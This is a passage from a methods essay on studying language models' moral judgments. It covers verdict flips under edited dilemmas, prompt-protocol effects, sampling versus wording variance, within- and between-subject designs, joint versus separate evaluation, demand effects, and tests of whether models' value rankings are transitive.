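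Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, wrote 11 edited versions of each post. Three made surface edits: removing a sentence, changing a trivial detail, or adding an irrelevant one such as the weather. Two changed the point of view. Six added a persuasive remark, such as "Everyone I talked to says I did the right thing". Two reviewers checked 100 edited posts and agreed that all of them kept the core conflict, and 94% passed every check.

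| Model | Surface edits | Point of view | Persuasion | Reported noise floor | Flips expected with no edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 7.3% | 17.2% | 12.1% | 3.9% | 1.3–2.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7.1% | 22.8% | 10.7% | 6.2% | 2.1–4.1% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 8.2% | 27.0% | 10.6% | 13.4% | 4.5–8.9% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 7.6% | 30.2% | 10.0% | 9.8% | 3.3–6.5% |
| All four | 7.5% | 24.3% | 10.8% | 8.3% | 2.8–5.5% |

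Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that the 7.5% flip rate for surface edits falls largely within a noise floor of 4% to 13%. But the two figures measure different things. The floor matches the share of posts on which the three original runs were not unanimous, while a flip is a new verdict that differs from the majority of those three. If a model gives one of two verdicts 90% of the time, three runs will fail to agree in 27% of cases, but a fourth run will differ from their majority in only 12%.

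In general, when two verdicts compete, an unedited prompt produces flips at a rate between one third and two thirds of the reported floor. The last column of the table applies this conversion. By this measure, surface edits flipped more verdicts than chance would for every model except DeepSeek V3, though only by a few percentage points. The excess may not be a fault in the models, because some surface edits were not trivial. One removed the narrator's height, age and weight from a post about body image.

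The persuasive remarks are harder to classify, because a friend's opinion is weak evidence about who was at fault. Some backfired. When the narrator added that they had done nothing wrong, the share of verdicts blaming the narrator rose by 1.9 percentage points.

A model's verdict was easiest to flip on posts where its answers already varied. To test this, van Nuenen and Sachdeva drew 15 answers per post for 200 posts, calculated the entropy from 14 of the answers, and used the remaining one as the reference for flips. The correlation between entropy and flips ranged from 0.23 for GPT-4.1 to 0.49 for DeepSeek V3 in the paper's results, though its abstract gives 0.37 to 0.71. A low average flip rate can therefore hide a group of close cases on which the verdict is nearly arbitrary.

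### Whether a new narrator leaves the facts alone

Changing the point of view flipped 24.3% of verdicts, well above any version of the floor. In 37.9% of the dilemmas, the verdict stayed the same after the surface edits but flipped when the point of view changed. Retelling the story in the third person flipped 27.3% of verdicts, compared with 21.3% for a first-person version without the forum's vocabulary. These flips count as instability only if the versions form equivalent pairs, and there are reasons to doubt that they do.

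A first-person account comes from someone with a stake in the judgment. A careful reader allows for what the narrator may have left out, and may take an admission of guilt as a sign of remorse. The same events told in the third person read like a neutral observer's findings, so it would be reasonable to trust the two accounts differently. A model may also be more tactful when judging the user than when judging a stranger in a story.

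The rewriting changed more than the pronouns. In one post, the narrator's former boyfriend had given the narrator a gaming chair and told the narrator to keep it after they broke up. The third-person excerpt printed in the paper calls him "their partner" and omits the breakup, which bears on who should have the chair. Another poster asked whether they were an "asshole" for calling spousal love conditional. The rewrite changed this to "at fault", which can also describe someone who made an honest mistake.

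The instructions may have changed as well. The paper describes the evaluation prompts as tailored to each narrative format in one passage and the instructions as identical in another. If the prompts did vary, the change in wording may have caused some of the flips, rather than the change in narrator.

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva acknowledge that their rewrites can alter the apparent agency, intent and social distance of the people involved. The 24.3% figure is therefore good evidence that narration affects these models' verdicts, but weaker evidence that it shouldn't. A tighter test would change only "I" to a named person, keep every fact and the final question the same, and have human readers check what each version leads them to assume.

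### Changing the instructions

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also varied the protocol (how the prompt sets up the task) for a sample of 1,200 original and edited posts. The standard prompt asked for a verdict and then an explanation. One alternative asked for the explanation first, and another moved the instructions into the system message, a separate field for standing instructions. Agreement between such structured protocols was only 67.6%.

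On the unedited posts in the sample, asking for the explanation first changed 22.8% of verdicts, and moving the instructions changed 22.5%. Models varied widely around these averages. Moving the instructions changed 39% of GPT-4.1's verdicts but only 11% of Claude's. Four reasoning models, which deliberate longer before answering, still had an overall flip rate of 19.4% on the same 1,200 posts.

Another version of the prompt removed the instructions and left only the post. The models then mostly offered support and practical advice, and the share of responses blaming the narrator fell from 38.2% to 9.2%. Compared with the standard prompt, 55% of verdicts changed. Some of these changes may be classification errors, because another model had to turn the advice into a verdict. Two people who classified 100 responses in the same way agreed only 66.1% of the time.

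The paper concludes that protocol matters more than any other factor it tested, but the comparison is not quite fair because the samples used for the edits and the protocols had different mixes of verdicts. In the full set, used for the edits, the models blamed the other party in 55.6% of their original verdicts, and those verdicts are the most stable. The protocol sample had equal numbers of four kinds of verdict, based on GPT-4.1's answers, so it had a larger share of the less stable kinds. Testing the edits and the protocols on the same posts in the same proportions would show how much of the difference remains.

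### How little of the variation is sampling

In Huang's rating questions, rewording a question changed the answers more than repeating it did. For the median model configuration, repeats accounted for 9.8% of the variance across forms, and differences between the forms accounted for the rest. The largest share for repeats was 27.9%, for GPT-5.6-Luna at its low reasoning setting. When Huang repeated one form of a question about a dilemma, all the answers were the same in 40% of cases, even at temperature 1.

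The choice between a 0 to 10 scale and a 0 to 100 scale explained only 2% to 3% of the form variance. The choice of whether to ask what was acceptable, what was right or what one should do explained 44.6%, so a researcher who wants a steadier rating would do better to vary that wording than the scale.

If a single rating has a variance of 1, with 0.9 from the form and 0.1 from sampling, the average of 100 calls with one form has a variance of 0.9 + 0.1/100, or 0.901. The average of ten forms with one call each has a variance of 0.9/10 + 0.1/10, or 0.10, with a tenth as many calls. The split between form and sampling may be different for yes-no verdicts, especially on close cases.

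### Comparing models with people who answer twice

People also change their minds about the same question, so perfect repeatability is the wrong standard for a model. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2023) asked people to judge the same moral dilemmas again later. *On the Stability of Moral Preferences* describes a study that repeated questions over ten sessions about which patient should receive a kidney. Hosseini and colleagues note that research on kidney allocation has found substantial instability in individuals' answers.

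Hosseini and colleagues report how often each of their models gave its most common rating across ten sessions. The median across models ranged from 63% to 84%, depending on the question. A researcher could use these figures to rank models against people only after scoring the human answers in the same way, because on a five- or seven-point scale this measure counts a move from "agree" to "strongly agree" as a change, just as it counts a reversal.

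Retesting a person also measures something different from retesting a model. A person may remember last week's answer and repeat it, which makes the judgment look steadier than it is. They may also have reconsidered the case, slept badly, or talked to a friend with kidney disease. None of this applies to a model's second call, so any disagreement with the first comes from sampling alone, provided that the company hasn't changed the model.

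Human retest rates help set a limit on how much agreement to expect from a model. If people repeat their own verdicts on a set of close dilemmas 85% of the time, a model that matches their first verdicts 85% of the time predicts those verdicts about as well as their own second answers do. To score 100%, the model would also have to reproduce the noise in their first verdicts.

### Why calls are not participants

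In an experiment with 4,000 people, each person has a separate upbringing and set of convictions, and researchers can use the sample to learn about a population. Four thousand calls to one model are repeated draws from the same system. If the model answers "wrong" in 60% of them, that figure describes how it responds to this prompt, not how many people in any group would give the same answer.

Hosseini and colleagues call each session "a fresh participant", but their confidence intervals reflect variation between models, so they do not count ten sessions as ten people when they measure uncertainty. Huang uses the dilemma as the unit of analysis, so the 18 dilemmas provide at most 18 independent units. Huang writes that the 1.35 million calls produce "stable cell estimates, not degrees of freedom".

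An example shows how much the choice matters. Suppose a researcher tests whether a bad motive makes acts look worse, using 20 pairs like Anna's and 100 calls per vignette. The model answers "wrong" on about half the calls for each vignette. The true effect of motive varies across pairs with a standard deviation of 0.30, since curiosity may matter a lot for a nurse and little for someone who returns a library book late.

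Treating all 4,000 calls as separate people, with 2,000 in each condition, gives a standard error of

√(0.25/2,000 + 0.25/2,000) ≈ 0.016

where 0.25 is the variance of a yes-no answer at a rate of one half. This describes the average over these exact 20 pairs. It ignores the fact that another 20 pairs would have had other effects. For a claim about new pairs of the same kind, the measured difference in each pair has the variance

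0.30² + 0.25/100 + 0.25/100 = 0.095

and the standard error of the average is √(0.095/20), or about 0.069, more than four times as large. The researcher doesn't need to know the 0.30 in advance. Dividing the standard deviation of the 20 measured differences by √20 estimates the same quantity.

Suppose the average effect is 0.10. With the smaller standard error, the 95% interval runs from about 0.07 to 0.13, and motive clearly matters. With the larger one, it runs from about −0.04 to 0.24, so a new set of pairs might show no effect.

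| Pairs | Calls per vignette | Total calls | Standard error for new pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100 | 4,000 | 0.069 |
| 20 | 1,000 | 40,000 | 0.067 |
| 40 | 100 | 8,000 | 0.049 |
| 40 | 50 | 4,000 | 0.050 |
| 200 | 10 | 4,000 | 0.026 |

Making ten times as many calls per vignette barely helps, because almost all of the 0.095 comes from differences between pairs. Doubling the number of pairs helps a lot, even with the same total number of calls. The obstacle is writing and auditing 200 good pairs. Ten versions of Anna's story set in different hospital departments would not count as ten pairs, because anything peculiar to that story would recur in each version.

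### Stable answers that miss the difference

If a model answered "wrong" to everything, its noise floor and entropy would both be zero. It would therefore score better on measures of stability than a model whose answers reflected Anna's reason but occasionally varied when the question was repeated.

Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, suspect something similar in how models justify their choices. They gave 13 models six classic dilemmas, including the trolley problem, a case of stolen food and a broken promise. Another model sorted the explanations into psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development, which run from avoiding punishment to following universal principles. Stages 5 and 6 accounted for 86% of the responses, compared with roughly 20% in the study's human norms.

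The dilemma made little difference to the average stage, which ranged from 5.28 for the stolen food to 5.61 for the trolley problem. The intraclass correlation, a measure of consistency across the dilemmas, was above 0.90 for all 13 models. Kasat and colleagues infer that the models apply a fixed style of moral language and do not adapt their reasoning to the problem.

Answers can still differ when their stages are nearly identical. Someone who appeals to human dignity both to condemn a lie and to excuse a theft would get the same stage each time, and we would expect a thoughtful person to have consistent principles. The result shows that the *kind* of justification hardly varies, not that the verdicts ignore the facts of each case. It is more telling that some models, including Llama 4 Scout and GPT-OSS-120B, gave high-stage justifications for choices that fitted a lower stage. This suggests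 that these models' justifications are a poor guide to what drives their choices.

A model's answer to one question can also stay steady across scenarios while its answer to another changes. The models Hosseini and colleagues tested preferred random allocation, but they rated a patient as much less responsible for his kidney failure when he had no way of knowing the risk. The allocations alone would have shown little of this sensitivity to the patients' histories.

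## What within-subject and between-subject mean for a language model

If a call to a model does not count as a participant, researchers testing a model must decide what does. Psychologists rarely face this question because their participants are people. Their main decision is how many versions of a scenario each person should see.

### The two designs in people

In a between-subject design, each participant sees only one of the versions being compared, while in a within-subject design each participant sees several or all of them. For the nurse pair, a researcher could show the allergy-check version to 50 people and the curiosity version to another 50, or show both versions to the same 50.

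*Within-Subjects Designs* (Greenwald, 1976) compares within-subject and between-subject designs. The main advantage of a within-subject design is precision. People differ in how harshly they judge everything, which makes the effect of the nurse's reason harder to see. When each person judges both vignettes, their general harshness affects both ratings and cancels out when one is subtracted from the other.

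Suppose ratings of each vignette have a standard deviation of 20 points across people, and one person's two ratings correlate at 0.7. With n people per vignette, the variance of the measured difference is

- between subjects: (20² + 20²)/n
- within subjects: 2 × 20² × (1 − 0.7)/n

With n = 50 per condition, the standard error is 4.0 for a between-subject design and 2.2 for a within-subject design. A within-subject design would need only 15 people to reach a standard error of 4.0, compared with 100 people for a between-subject design.

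Greenwald describes three problems with within-subject designs. People may get better at a task with practice. One treatment may still be affecting them when the researcher measures the next, as when a drug has not left the bloodstream. This is the original sense of carryover. People may also notice what is changing and work out the hypothesis, which Greenwald calls sensitization. His example is a worker whose room gets brighter and dimmer at intervals. The worker can easily tell that the study is about lighting, and may then work as the researcher seems to expect.

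Greenwald argues that a single treatment is a context too, so a between-subject design doesn't give a true answer that a within-subject design merely approximates. In a reaction-time experiment, people who always wait half a second for the signal learn to be ready after half a second. They form expectations even though they never experience the other intervals.

### Why 9 can seem larger than 221

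A well-known 1999 experiment by the psychologist Michael Birnbaum shows how between-subject ratings can mislead. He asked people to rate how large a number was, from 1 for "very very small" to 10 for "very very large". One group rated 9 and another rated 221, and the average rating was higher for 9. Birnbaum's explanation was that people compared 9 with other single-digit numbers, among which it is large, and 221 with other three-digit numbers, among which it is small.

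In *Illusory inconsistencies in judgment*, Leong, McKenzie and colleagues (2019) found that this explanation was wrong for these two numbers. They reproduced the result on the original scale, with average ratings of 6.10 for 9 and 4.51 for 221. But 221 received higher ratings than 9 on a slider without numbers and on a scale from 1 to 1,000. Over half of the people who rated 9 on the original scale had answered "9", while people rating 221 could not answer "221" on that scale.

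Birnbaum's general warning still held, however. On the slider, separate groups rated 9 as larger than 009, and −2 as larger than 2. The leading zeros suggest a comparison with three-digit numbers, and the minus sign suggests one with negative numbers. Everyone in the experiment presumably knew that 2 is larger than −2, but the ratings conflicted with this because people rated each number against a different standard.

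Moral ratings from separate calls carry the same risk. The allergy vignette might lead the model to compare the act with a careful nurse's small shortcuts. Opening a file without permission looks fairly bad next to those, so the model might rate its wrongness at 45 out of 100. The curiosity vignette might lead the model to compare the act with serious breaches, such as selling a celebrity's records, and so to rate a quick look at only 50. The 5-point gap would then greatly understate how much the reason matters. One-word verdicts carry this risk too, because the model's threshold for "wrong" can shift in the same way.

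One remedy is to define the ends of the scale by the same concrete acts in both calls, such as 0 for taking too long a lunch break and 100 for selling patients' records. This gives the model a common standard without showing it the other vignette. The original 9-and-221 result also suggests avoiding numbers in a vignette that fall within the range of the rating scale. If a vignette mentions nine patients and the scale runs from 1 to 10, a "9" in the reply is hard to interpret.

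### Four candidates for the subject

A human participant can answer several questions, keeps the same character from one to the next, remembers the earlier ones, and is one member of a population. Nothing in an experiment on a language model has all four of these properties.

| Candidate | What stays the same across the two vignettes | What adding more of them shows |
|---|---|---|
| Call | Nothing, if each call contains one vignette | How the model's answers to this prompt vary |
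| Conversation | The text so far, including earlier answers | How conversations with this model vary |
| Persona | A description in the prompt | How answers vary with the description |
| Model | The trained network and its settings | How models differ |

The call is the easiest unit to count, but two fresh calls are independent draws, so pairing the 17th answer about the allergy check with the 17th answer about curiosity doesn't improve precision. The correlation of 0.7 in the human example came from each person's consistent tendency to judge more or less harshly, and individual calls have no such tendency.

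A conversation is closer to a human subject because it has something like a memory, and an early verdict can bias later ones. But this bias comes entirely from the text, so a researcher who copies the text into a new call also copies the bias.

A persona is a character that the prompt assigns to the model, such as a 54-year-old retired nurse from Ohio. Gui and Toubia describe how researchers create "silicon samples", sets of personas whose demographic traits and political beliefs match those of a national population. Researchers can use the same persona in two separate calls. Because personas can differ from one another in ways that persist across calls, pairing each persona's two answers can be useful.

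The weakness is that a few lines of text don't specify a whole person. In Gui and Toubia's supermarket simulations, the model even gave an unspecified customer different demographic traits at different prices, so the customer at $2 and the one at $8 were different people. When they fixed the demographics by creating 500 personas for each product, the results came closer to those of real shoppers but were still somewhat distorted.

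They also cite a replication of 11 behavioral economics experiments. The simulated people matched the answers of the individuals they represented quite accurately, but reproduced only about half of the differences between experimental conditions. A contrast pair measures this kind of difference, so even if a persona answers like a retired nurse, it may not respond to Anna's reason as a retired nurse would.

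For most questions about a model's moral judgments, the model itself is the best candidate, because it is what the claim is about. A study of one model is then a study of one subject, however many calls it includes. With several models, each one can serve as its own control:

| Model | Chance of "wrong", allergy check | Chance of "wrong", curiosity | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
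| Y | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Z | 0.65 | 0.85 | 0.20 |

In these invented results, every model judges curiosity more harshly by 0.20 to 0.30. If a researcher gave only the allergy check to Z and only curiosity to X, the allergy check would seem worse by 0.30. Giving both vignettes to every model avoids this error, just as in an experiment with people. But three models are a small sample, and models trained on much of the same text are not independent members of a population.

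### Two meanings of "within-subject"

When psychologists call a comparison within-subject, they imply that the same respondent answers both items, which we call a *shared respondent*, and that the respondent has seen both items by the time of the last answer, which we call *shared exposure*. In people, a shared respondent guarantees shared exposure, because nobody can judge two vignettes without having read them. With a language model, a researcher can have either one without the other.

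| Set-up | Same respondent for both? | Has the respondent seen the other vignette? |
|---|---|---|
| Two groups of people, one vignette each | No | No |
| One group of people, both vignettes in turn | Yes | When judging the second |
| Separate calls to one model | Yes | No |
| One conversation with a model | Yes | When judging the second |
| Joint presentation to a model | Yes | Yes |
| Model X reads the allergy check and model Y's verdict on it, then judges curiosity | No | Yes |

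Researchers use separate calls to imitate both between-subject and within-subject human experiments. Gui and Toubia note that these studies put one condition in each prompt in either case. A paper that describes such a study only as "within-subject" omits what each call contained, which is the most important fact.

Separate calls to one model combine advantages of within-subject and between-subject designs in a way that no experiment with people can. The respondent is the same, so a difference between responses to the two vignettes can't come from differences in temperament between people. The calls are also independent, so there is no carryover, practice or fatigue, and the order of the vignettes doesn't need balancing.

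The model may still assume different facts about the ward in each call. It may also apply a different standard to each vignette, as Birnbaum warned. And separate verdicts don't show whether the model would give both if the cases were presented together. If it judges Anna's act wrong in one call and the same act by a nurse named Laura acceptable in another, it might treat them alike when given both, or it might write a justification for the difference.

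Presenting each vignette in a separate call keeps the other out of the prompt, but if the researcher took the pair from a published paper, the model may have been trained on a text that discusses both. Greenwald raises a similar point about people, whose experience outside the laboratory can supply a context that the experimenter left out. New vignettes reduce this problem, which is extreme for the lever and footbridge cases.

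### What separate groups can't reveal

Showing the same person both scenarios is a problem when a researcher wants to know how that person judges a case alone, but some questions require it. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021), in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, argue that between-subject designs alone cannot establish how widespread framing effects are. A framing effect is a change in judgment caused by describing the same case differently. They write that all earlier experiments on moral framing had used separate groups, even though philosophers cited them as evidence that individuals' moral judgments are unreliable.

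Suppose 60% of one group accept an act under one description, and 40% of another group accept it under a second description. If everyone who would change their answer would change it in the same direction, 20% of people are susceptible to the framing. But if the 60% who accept the act under the first description would all reject it under the second, and the other 40% would do the reverse, everyone is susceptible. The two group averages are consistent with any figure from 20% to 100%, and only asking the same people twice can narrow that range.

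Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong did this for four types of framing and concluded that the results strengthened the case that some moral judgments are unreliable.

When the subjects are separate calls to a model, the question of how many would change their answer between the two descriptions mostly doesn't arise. No individual behind a call has an unknown answer to the other description, so the model's probabilities of accepting the act, 0.60 under one description and 0.40 under the other, are all there is to find. The question does arise when the subjects are personas. If 60% of 500 personas accept the act under one description and 40% under the other, the researcher needs both answers from each persona, preferably several times, to find out how many change.

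### Joint and separate evaluation

Seeing two options side by side can reverse people's preferences between them. *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999) reviews many such cases. In one study, people imagined settling a dispute with a neighbor. When they compared two settlements, 75% found $600 for themselves and $800 for the neighbor more acceptable than $500 each. When they rated settlements one at a time, 71% gave the equal split the higher rating.

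In another study, the owner of an imaginary firm had to decide what salary to offer two programmers. One had written 70 programs in a certain language and had a grade average of 3.0 out of 5. The other had written 10 programs and had an average of 4.9.

| | 70 programs, grades of 3.0 | 10 programs, grades of 4.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Both candidates shown together | $33,200 | $31,200 |
| Each person saw only one candidate | $26,800 | $32,700 |

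Hsee and colleagues explain the reversals by how easy each feature is to evaluate alone. Students know that 4.9 out of 5 is excellent, but they can't tell whether 70 programs is a lot until they see a candidate with 10. Features that are hard to evaluate alone therefore count for more in joint evaluation. The same explanation fits a finding by Hsee (1998) about two sets of dinnerware. When each person saw only one set, people valued 24 intact pieces more highly than a set that contained the same 24, seven more intact pieces and a few broken ones. People who saw both sets valued the larger one more. Broken pieces are an obvious flaw even in a set seen alone, but 31 intact pieces seem like a lot only when compared with 24.

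Moral judgments can reverse as well. *Moral preference reversals* (Landy, Lemli and colleagues, 2024) reports six studies with 719 people in total. People rated directly killing one person to save many as worse than indirectly killing one person to save a few in separate evaluation, but as better in joint evaluation. The number of people saved may work like the number of programs, since "many" matters more to people when they see it next to "few", while they feel the horror of killing someone directly without any comparison.

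The reversal also appeared when the same people made both kinds of judgment. This suggests that having seen both cases at some point is not the same as seeing them together. Hsee and colleagues count a judgment as purely separate only if each person sees one option. People who rate both options at different times may recall the first when they reach the second, so their judgments fall somewhere between separate and joint. For a language model, a fresh call for each vignette is the purely separate case, and showing the vignettes one after another in the same conversation is the mixed case. In the mixed case, the model still has the exact wording of the first vignette in its context, so its judgments may be closer to joint than those of a person who remembers only the gist.

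A researcher can use evaluability to predict a model's results before testing it. In the nurse pair, curiosity is easy to recognize as a poor reason, so showing the allergy check beside it should add little. If the vignettes instead said that Anna opened 12 files or 40 files, the number should matter more in a joint presentation than in separate calls, because 12 is hard to judge on its own. A model may have learned what is typical in more fields than most people have, and if so, the difference should be smaller than in people. Landy and colleagues' dilemmas would be a stricter test, because the predicted result is a full reversal.

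### What people do when they can reconsider

*Fallible but improvable*, a study presented at a 2026 conference, tested which kind of evaluation makes people more consistent. In its main experiment, 1,313 people judged five pairs of morally equivalent cases on a six-point scale. The inconsistency score is the sum of the differences between the two answers in each pair, and ranges from 0 to 25. People then judged the cases again in one of three ways.

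| Second round | First score | Second score | Average reduction per person | Inconsistent pairs fully resolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate screens again | 5.11 | 3.68 | 23% | 38% |
| Both cases on one screen | 5.10 | 2.98 | 38% | 52% |
| One screen, after a prompt to check their consistency | 5.26 | 2.82 | 48% | 51% |

Joint evaluation, with both cases on one screen, had a statistically significant 15-point advantage over repeated separate evaluation. Adding a prompt that showed people their earlier answers and asked whether those answers were consistent gained another 10 points, but this gain was not significant (p = 0.069). The prompt's effect looks even smaller in the average scores, which fell by 42% with joint evaluation alone and by 46% with the prompt added.

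The explicit prompt had only a small additional effect, which is some evidence that people did not become more consistent just because the single screen revealed what the researchers wanted. If that were the reason, the explicit prompt should have helped much more, since it made the aim obvious. However, the p-value does not rule out a real additional effect. Consistency is also easier to measure than correctness. Someone who rates two equivalent cases 2 and 5 can become consistent by settling on either number, and at most one of them can be right.

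If a researcher repeats this experiment's separate condition on a model using fresh calls, the inconsistency should not fall, apart from sampling noise, because no call in the second round has access to the first. The human participants in that condition had already read all ten cases, so the closest equivalent is one long conversation in which the cases come up again one at a time. Comparing this conversation with fresh calls would show the effect of having seen the cases, and comparing it with a joint second round would show the effect of placing them together.

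### Which judgment to believe

The argument for joint evaluation is that comparing cases helps the judge use features that are hard to evaluate alone and notice when similar cases have been treated differently. Most people in *Fallible but improvable* became more consistent when they saw both cases on one screen, reducing 68% of their inconsistent pairs. Philosophers also tend to trust a verdict more if it survives comparison with other cases. Joint presentation therefore seems the better choice for studying a model's most considered judgments.

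Someone who prefers separate evaluation can reply that few cases come in matched pairs. A nurse who asks a model for advice describes one file and one patient, without adding a second nurse who is identical except for her reason. How the model judges a pair is then a poor guide to how it will respond to her, even if it judges more wisely when it sees both cases.

Comparison can also distort judgments, because when two texts differ in one feature, that feature gets attention it might not deserve. Gui and Toubia mention research on consumer surveys in which people gave minor attributes too much weight when these appeared next to major ones. When the nurse pair is presented jointly, only the reason differs, and the missing permission may get less attention because both cases share it.

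Judgments can reverse between the two modes without either mode being mistaken. Leong and colleagues point out that the options shown are information. Someone who sees programmers with 10 and 70 programs learns roughly what range to expect, and can sensibly change the salary for either. Likewise, a model that gets both vignettes about Anna might treat curiosity and safety as the usual reasons for opening files on this ward, and judge each against the other.

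Greenwald recommends choosing between the two designs according to the setting in which the result will apply. People usually see advertisements and newspaper columns several at a time, so he prefers a within-subject design for studying how a source's credibility affects persuasion. Patients with a phobia usually get one therapy, so he prefers a between-subject design for comparing therapies. By the same reasoning, a model that answers single questions from the public should judge each scenario in a separate call, while a model that ranks a hospital's privacy complaints should get several at once. A model that reasons before answering may make the two designs harder to separate, because it may invent a comparison, such as a nurse who only wanted gossip, while judging the allergy check alone.

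### Demand effects and recognizing a test

A demand effect is a change in behavior caused by what participants believe the researcher wants. Greenwald gives the example of workers under changing lights. To prevent demand effects, researchers often keep participants unaware of the design. Putting each vignette in a separate call does the same for a model, because each prompt then contains only one of the two.

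Presenting both scenarios together makes it easy to see what a pair tests. If the only difference in an equivalent pair is that one nurse is called Anna and the other Fatima, the pair is obviously a check for prejudice, and a model will probably give both nurses the same verdict. A bias can show more easily in separate calls, where the model sees only one name at a time. In a contrast pair, the only visible difference is the one that is supposed to matter, so joint presentation can lead the model to give different verdicts. Joint presentation can therefore make a model look both fairer and more discerning than it would if it judged one case at a time.

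Training rewards answers that people approve of, and published tests of this kind often come with an explanation of the right answer. A prompt that resembles such a test may therefore lead a model to give the answer that usually follows it, even if the model has no wish to please.

A single vignette can look like a test too, because it is so tidy and demands a one-word reply. Separate calls keep the hypothesis out of the prompt but do not disguise the fact that someone is asking a test question. There are several ways to find out how much this matters:

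- In a separate call, the researcher can show the model one vignette and ask what the text is for and what the writer expects to find. A correct guess shows that the clues are there, but not that they influenced the verdict.
- The researcher can put the same facts into a realistic document, such as a complaint to a hospital's privacy office. If the verdict changes, recognition of a test is one explanation. The extra text is another, so both vignettes need the same document around them.
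- The researcher can add an explicit hint. One version says that the study expects the nurse's reason to matter, and another says that it expects the reason not to matter.

The most useful measurement is how much a hint changes the result. Suppose the gap between the vignettes is 0.60 without a hint, 0.66 with a hint that the reason should matter, and 0.52 with a hint that it should not. Even stating the hypothesis directly then changes the gap by less than 0.1, and a vague impression of being tested would presumably change it less. If the gap instead ranged from 0.20 to 0.90 depending on the hint, the result without a hint would be hard to trust. A small effect is reassuring but not conclusive, because a model might resist an obvious hint and still respond to a subtle one.

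Greenwald suggests camouflaging the important change in human experiments, for example by changing several unimportant features along with it. In a conversation with a model, the experimenter can put unrelated cases between the two nurse vignettes. Varying the weather and the time of day in the vignettes would also hide the contrast, but the experimenter has to balance these details across many calls. Otherwise, the nurse's reason is no longer the only difference between the two vignettes.

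Camouflage can't be combined with the disclosure that Gui and Toubia recommend for controlling the background, because the disclosure names the feature that changes.

### Giving people and models the same exposure

A comparison between a model and people can mislead even if both respond to the vignettes in exactly the same way. In the earlier example, ratings of the two nurses differed by 30 points when a vignette came first and by 42.5 points when averaged over both orders. If these figures held for both people and the model, but the human study used both vignettes in turn and the model study used separate calls, the researcher would report that the model is 12.5 points less sensitive to motive, entirely because the designs differed.

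Gui and Toubia acknowledge a mismatch of this kind. Each human participant answered questions about 40 products, while the model received each question in a separate call. They describe separate calls as standard practice, but the choice may have mattered for their argument. A person who sees one product for free and the next at double its normal price will soon suspect that the prices are arbitrary. The model saw only one price per call, so it had no such clue. Part of the reason the participants answered more sensibly than the model could be what they learned from seeing many prices. Running the 40 questions in one conversation would have tested this.

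Sauter and Schirmer took more care. Neither the people nor the models in their study had two versions of the same scenario to compare. The conditions still didn't match completely, because people answered questions about other scenarios in the same survey and the models did not.

To compare models with people, they pooled the human answers into a single "survey respondent" whose probability of breaking a rule is the share of people who chose to break it. The numbers are then comparable but mean different things. A share of 0.5 may come from two firmly opposed camps, while a model's 0.5 comes from one system that answers both ways. GPT-4o-mini agreed with this pooled respondent on 65% of the unmodified scenarios, the highest agreement among the best models from each developer. OpenHermes, a small open model, agreed on only 35%, yet its responses to added context followed people's more closely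 than GPT-4o-mini's did for stated consequences (a correlation of 0.52 against 0.40) and emotion (0.61 against 0.50). Each correlation is based on at most 20 scenarios, so a value of 0.40 has a 95% interval of roughly −0.05 to 0.7, and the ranking of models is very uncertain.

For the common human designs, the matching model runs are easy to state:

| What each person did | What each model run should contain |
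|---|---|
| Judged one vignette and nothing else | One fresh call with that vignette |
| Judged both vignettes in turn | One conversation with both, in the same mix of orders |
| Saw both before answering | A joint presentation |
| Judged one version of each of 20 scenarios | One conversation of 20 scenarios, with versions and order drawn as they were for people |

People and the model should get the same instructions and practice questions, and the same chance to go back and change an answer. Even then, a person gets bored around the 15th scenario and half forgets the first, while a model receives the full text of the first again with each new scenario. Equal exposure removes the differences that the researcher introduced, but not those that come from how people and models handle the same material. If an old human study can't be matched exactly, the researcher can run the model both in separate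 calls and in one conversation. The mismatch hardly matters if the model differs from people by 10 points in one format and 12 in the other, but if the differences are 2 and 20 points, the comparison needs new human data.

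## When many comparisons support a claim about a model's values

A comparison between two vignettes supports a claim about those two vignettes, but researchers usually want to describe a model's values more broadly. Suppose a model reads about a woman who swerves her car to run over a squirrel and a coach's wife who sponsors a bake sale for her husband's rival team, and picks the driver as morally worse. It is tempting to conclude that the model ranks care above loyalty, but that conclusion needs several premises:

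- The model responded to the acts, and not to the position or label of an option.
- The acts differ in which value they violate, and not only in how bad they are.
- The model treats the squirrel as a matter of care and the bake sale as a matter of loyalty, as the researcher does.
- Other violations of care and loyalty would give the same result.
- The model's choices among care, loyalty and other values fit together into one ranking.

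Wasson and colleagues tested the last premise directly, and their results bear on the others too.

### Why a ranking can't contain a cycle

A ranking must be transitive. If x is at least as wrong as y, and y is at least as wrong as z, x must be at least as wrong as z. Wasson and colleagues illustrate this with three military targets that differ only in collateral damage. Striking target A forces civilians to watch soldiers die, striking B destroys an ally's tank, and striking C destroys a religious site.

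Suppose a model judges A worse than B, B worse than C, and C worse than A. If each target had a fixed wrongness u, then u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A), so A would be worse than itself. The model may justify each choice sensibly, but the three choices can't all come from comparing fixed amounts of wrongness.

If a model's preferences form a cycle, its final choice depends on the order of the comparisons. If the model compares A with B and then compares the milder one with C, it strikes C. If it starts with B and C and then compares the milder one with A, it strikes A. Similarly, in the "money pump" argument, someone with cyclic preferences accepts a series of trades that each look like an improvement, and ends up with the original item and less money.

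### Three tests for a ranking

Wasson and colleagues took seven principles from Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological theory that sorts moral concerns into distinct kinds. The principles were physical care, emotional care, fairness, liberty, authority, loyalty and sanctity. The scenarios came in six blocks, ordered from the most severe violations to the mildest. Each block contained one single-sentence violation of each principle, which gives 21 pairs. Each pair appeared in both orders, so each model made 12 sets of 21 choices, and the five models together made 60 sets. The researchers read each choice from the probabilities of the answer tokens, so sampling variance did not affect the choices.

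Let P(x, y) be the probability that the model picks x as worse than y. The three tests are:

- **One ranking, followed at least half the time** (the weak utility model). Some ranking exists such that P(x, y) ≥ 0.5 whenever x is above y.
- **One ranking, followed at least 90% of the time** (the high certainty model). The same condition applies, with P(x, y) ≥ 0.9.
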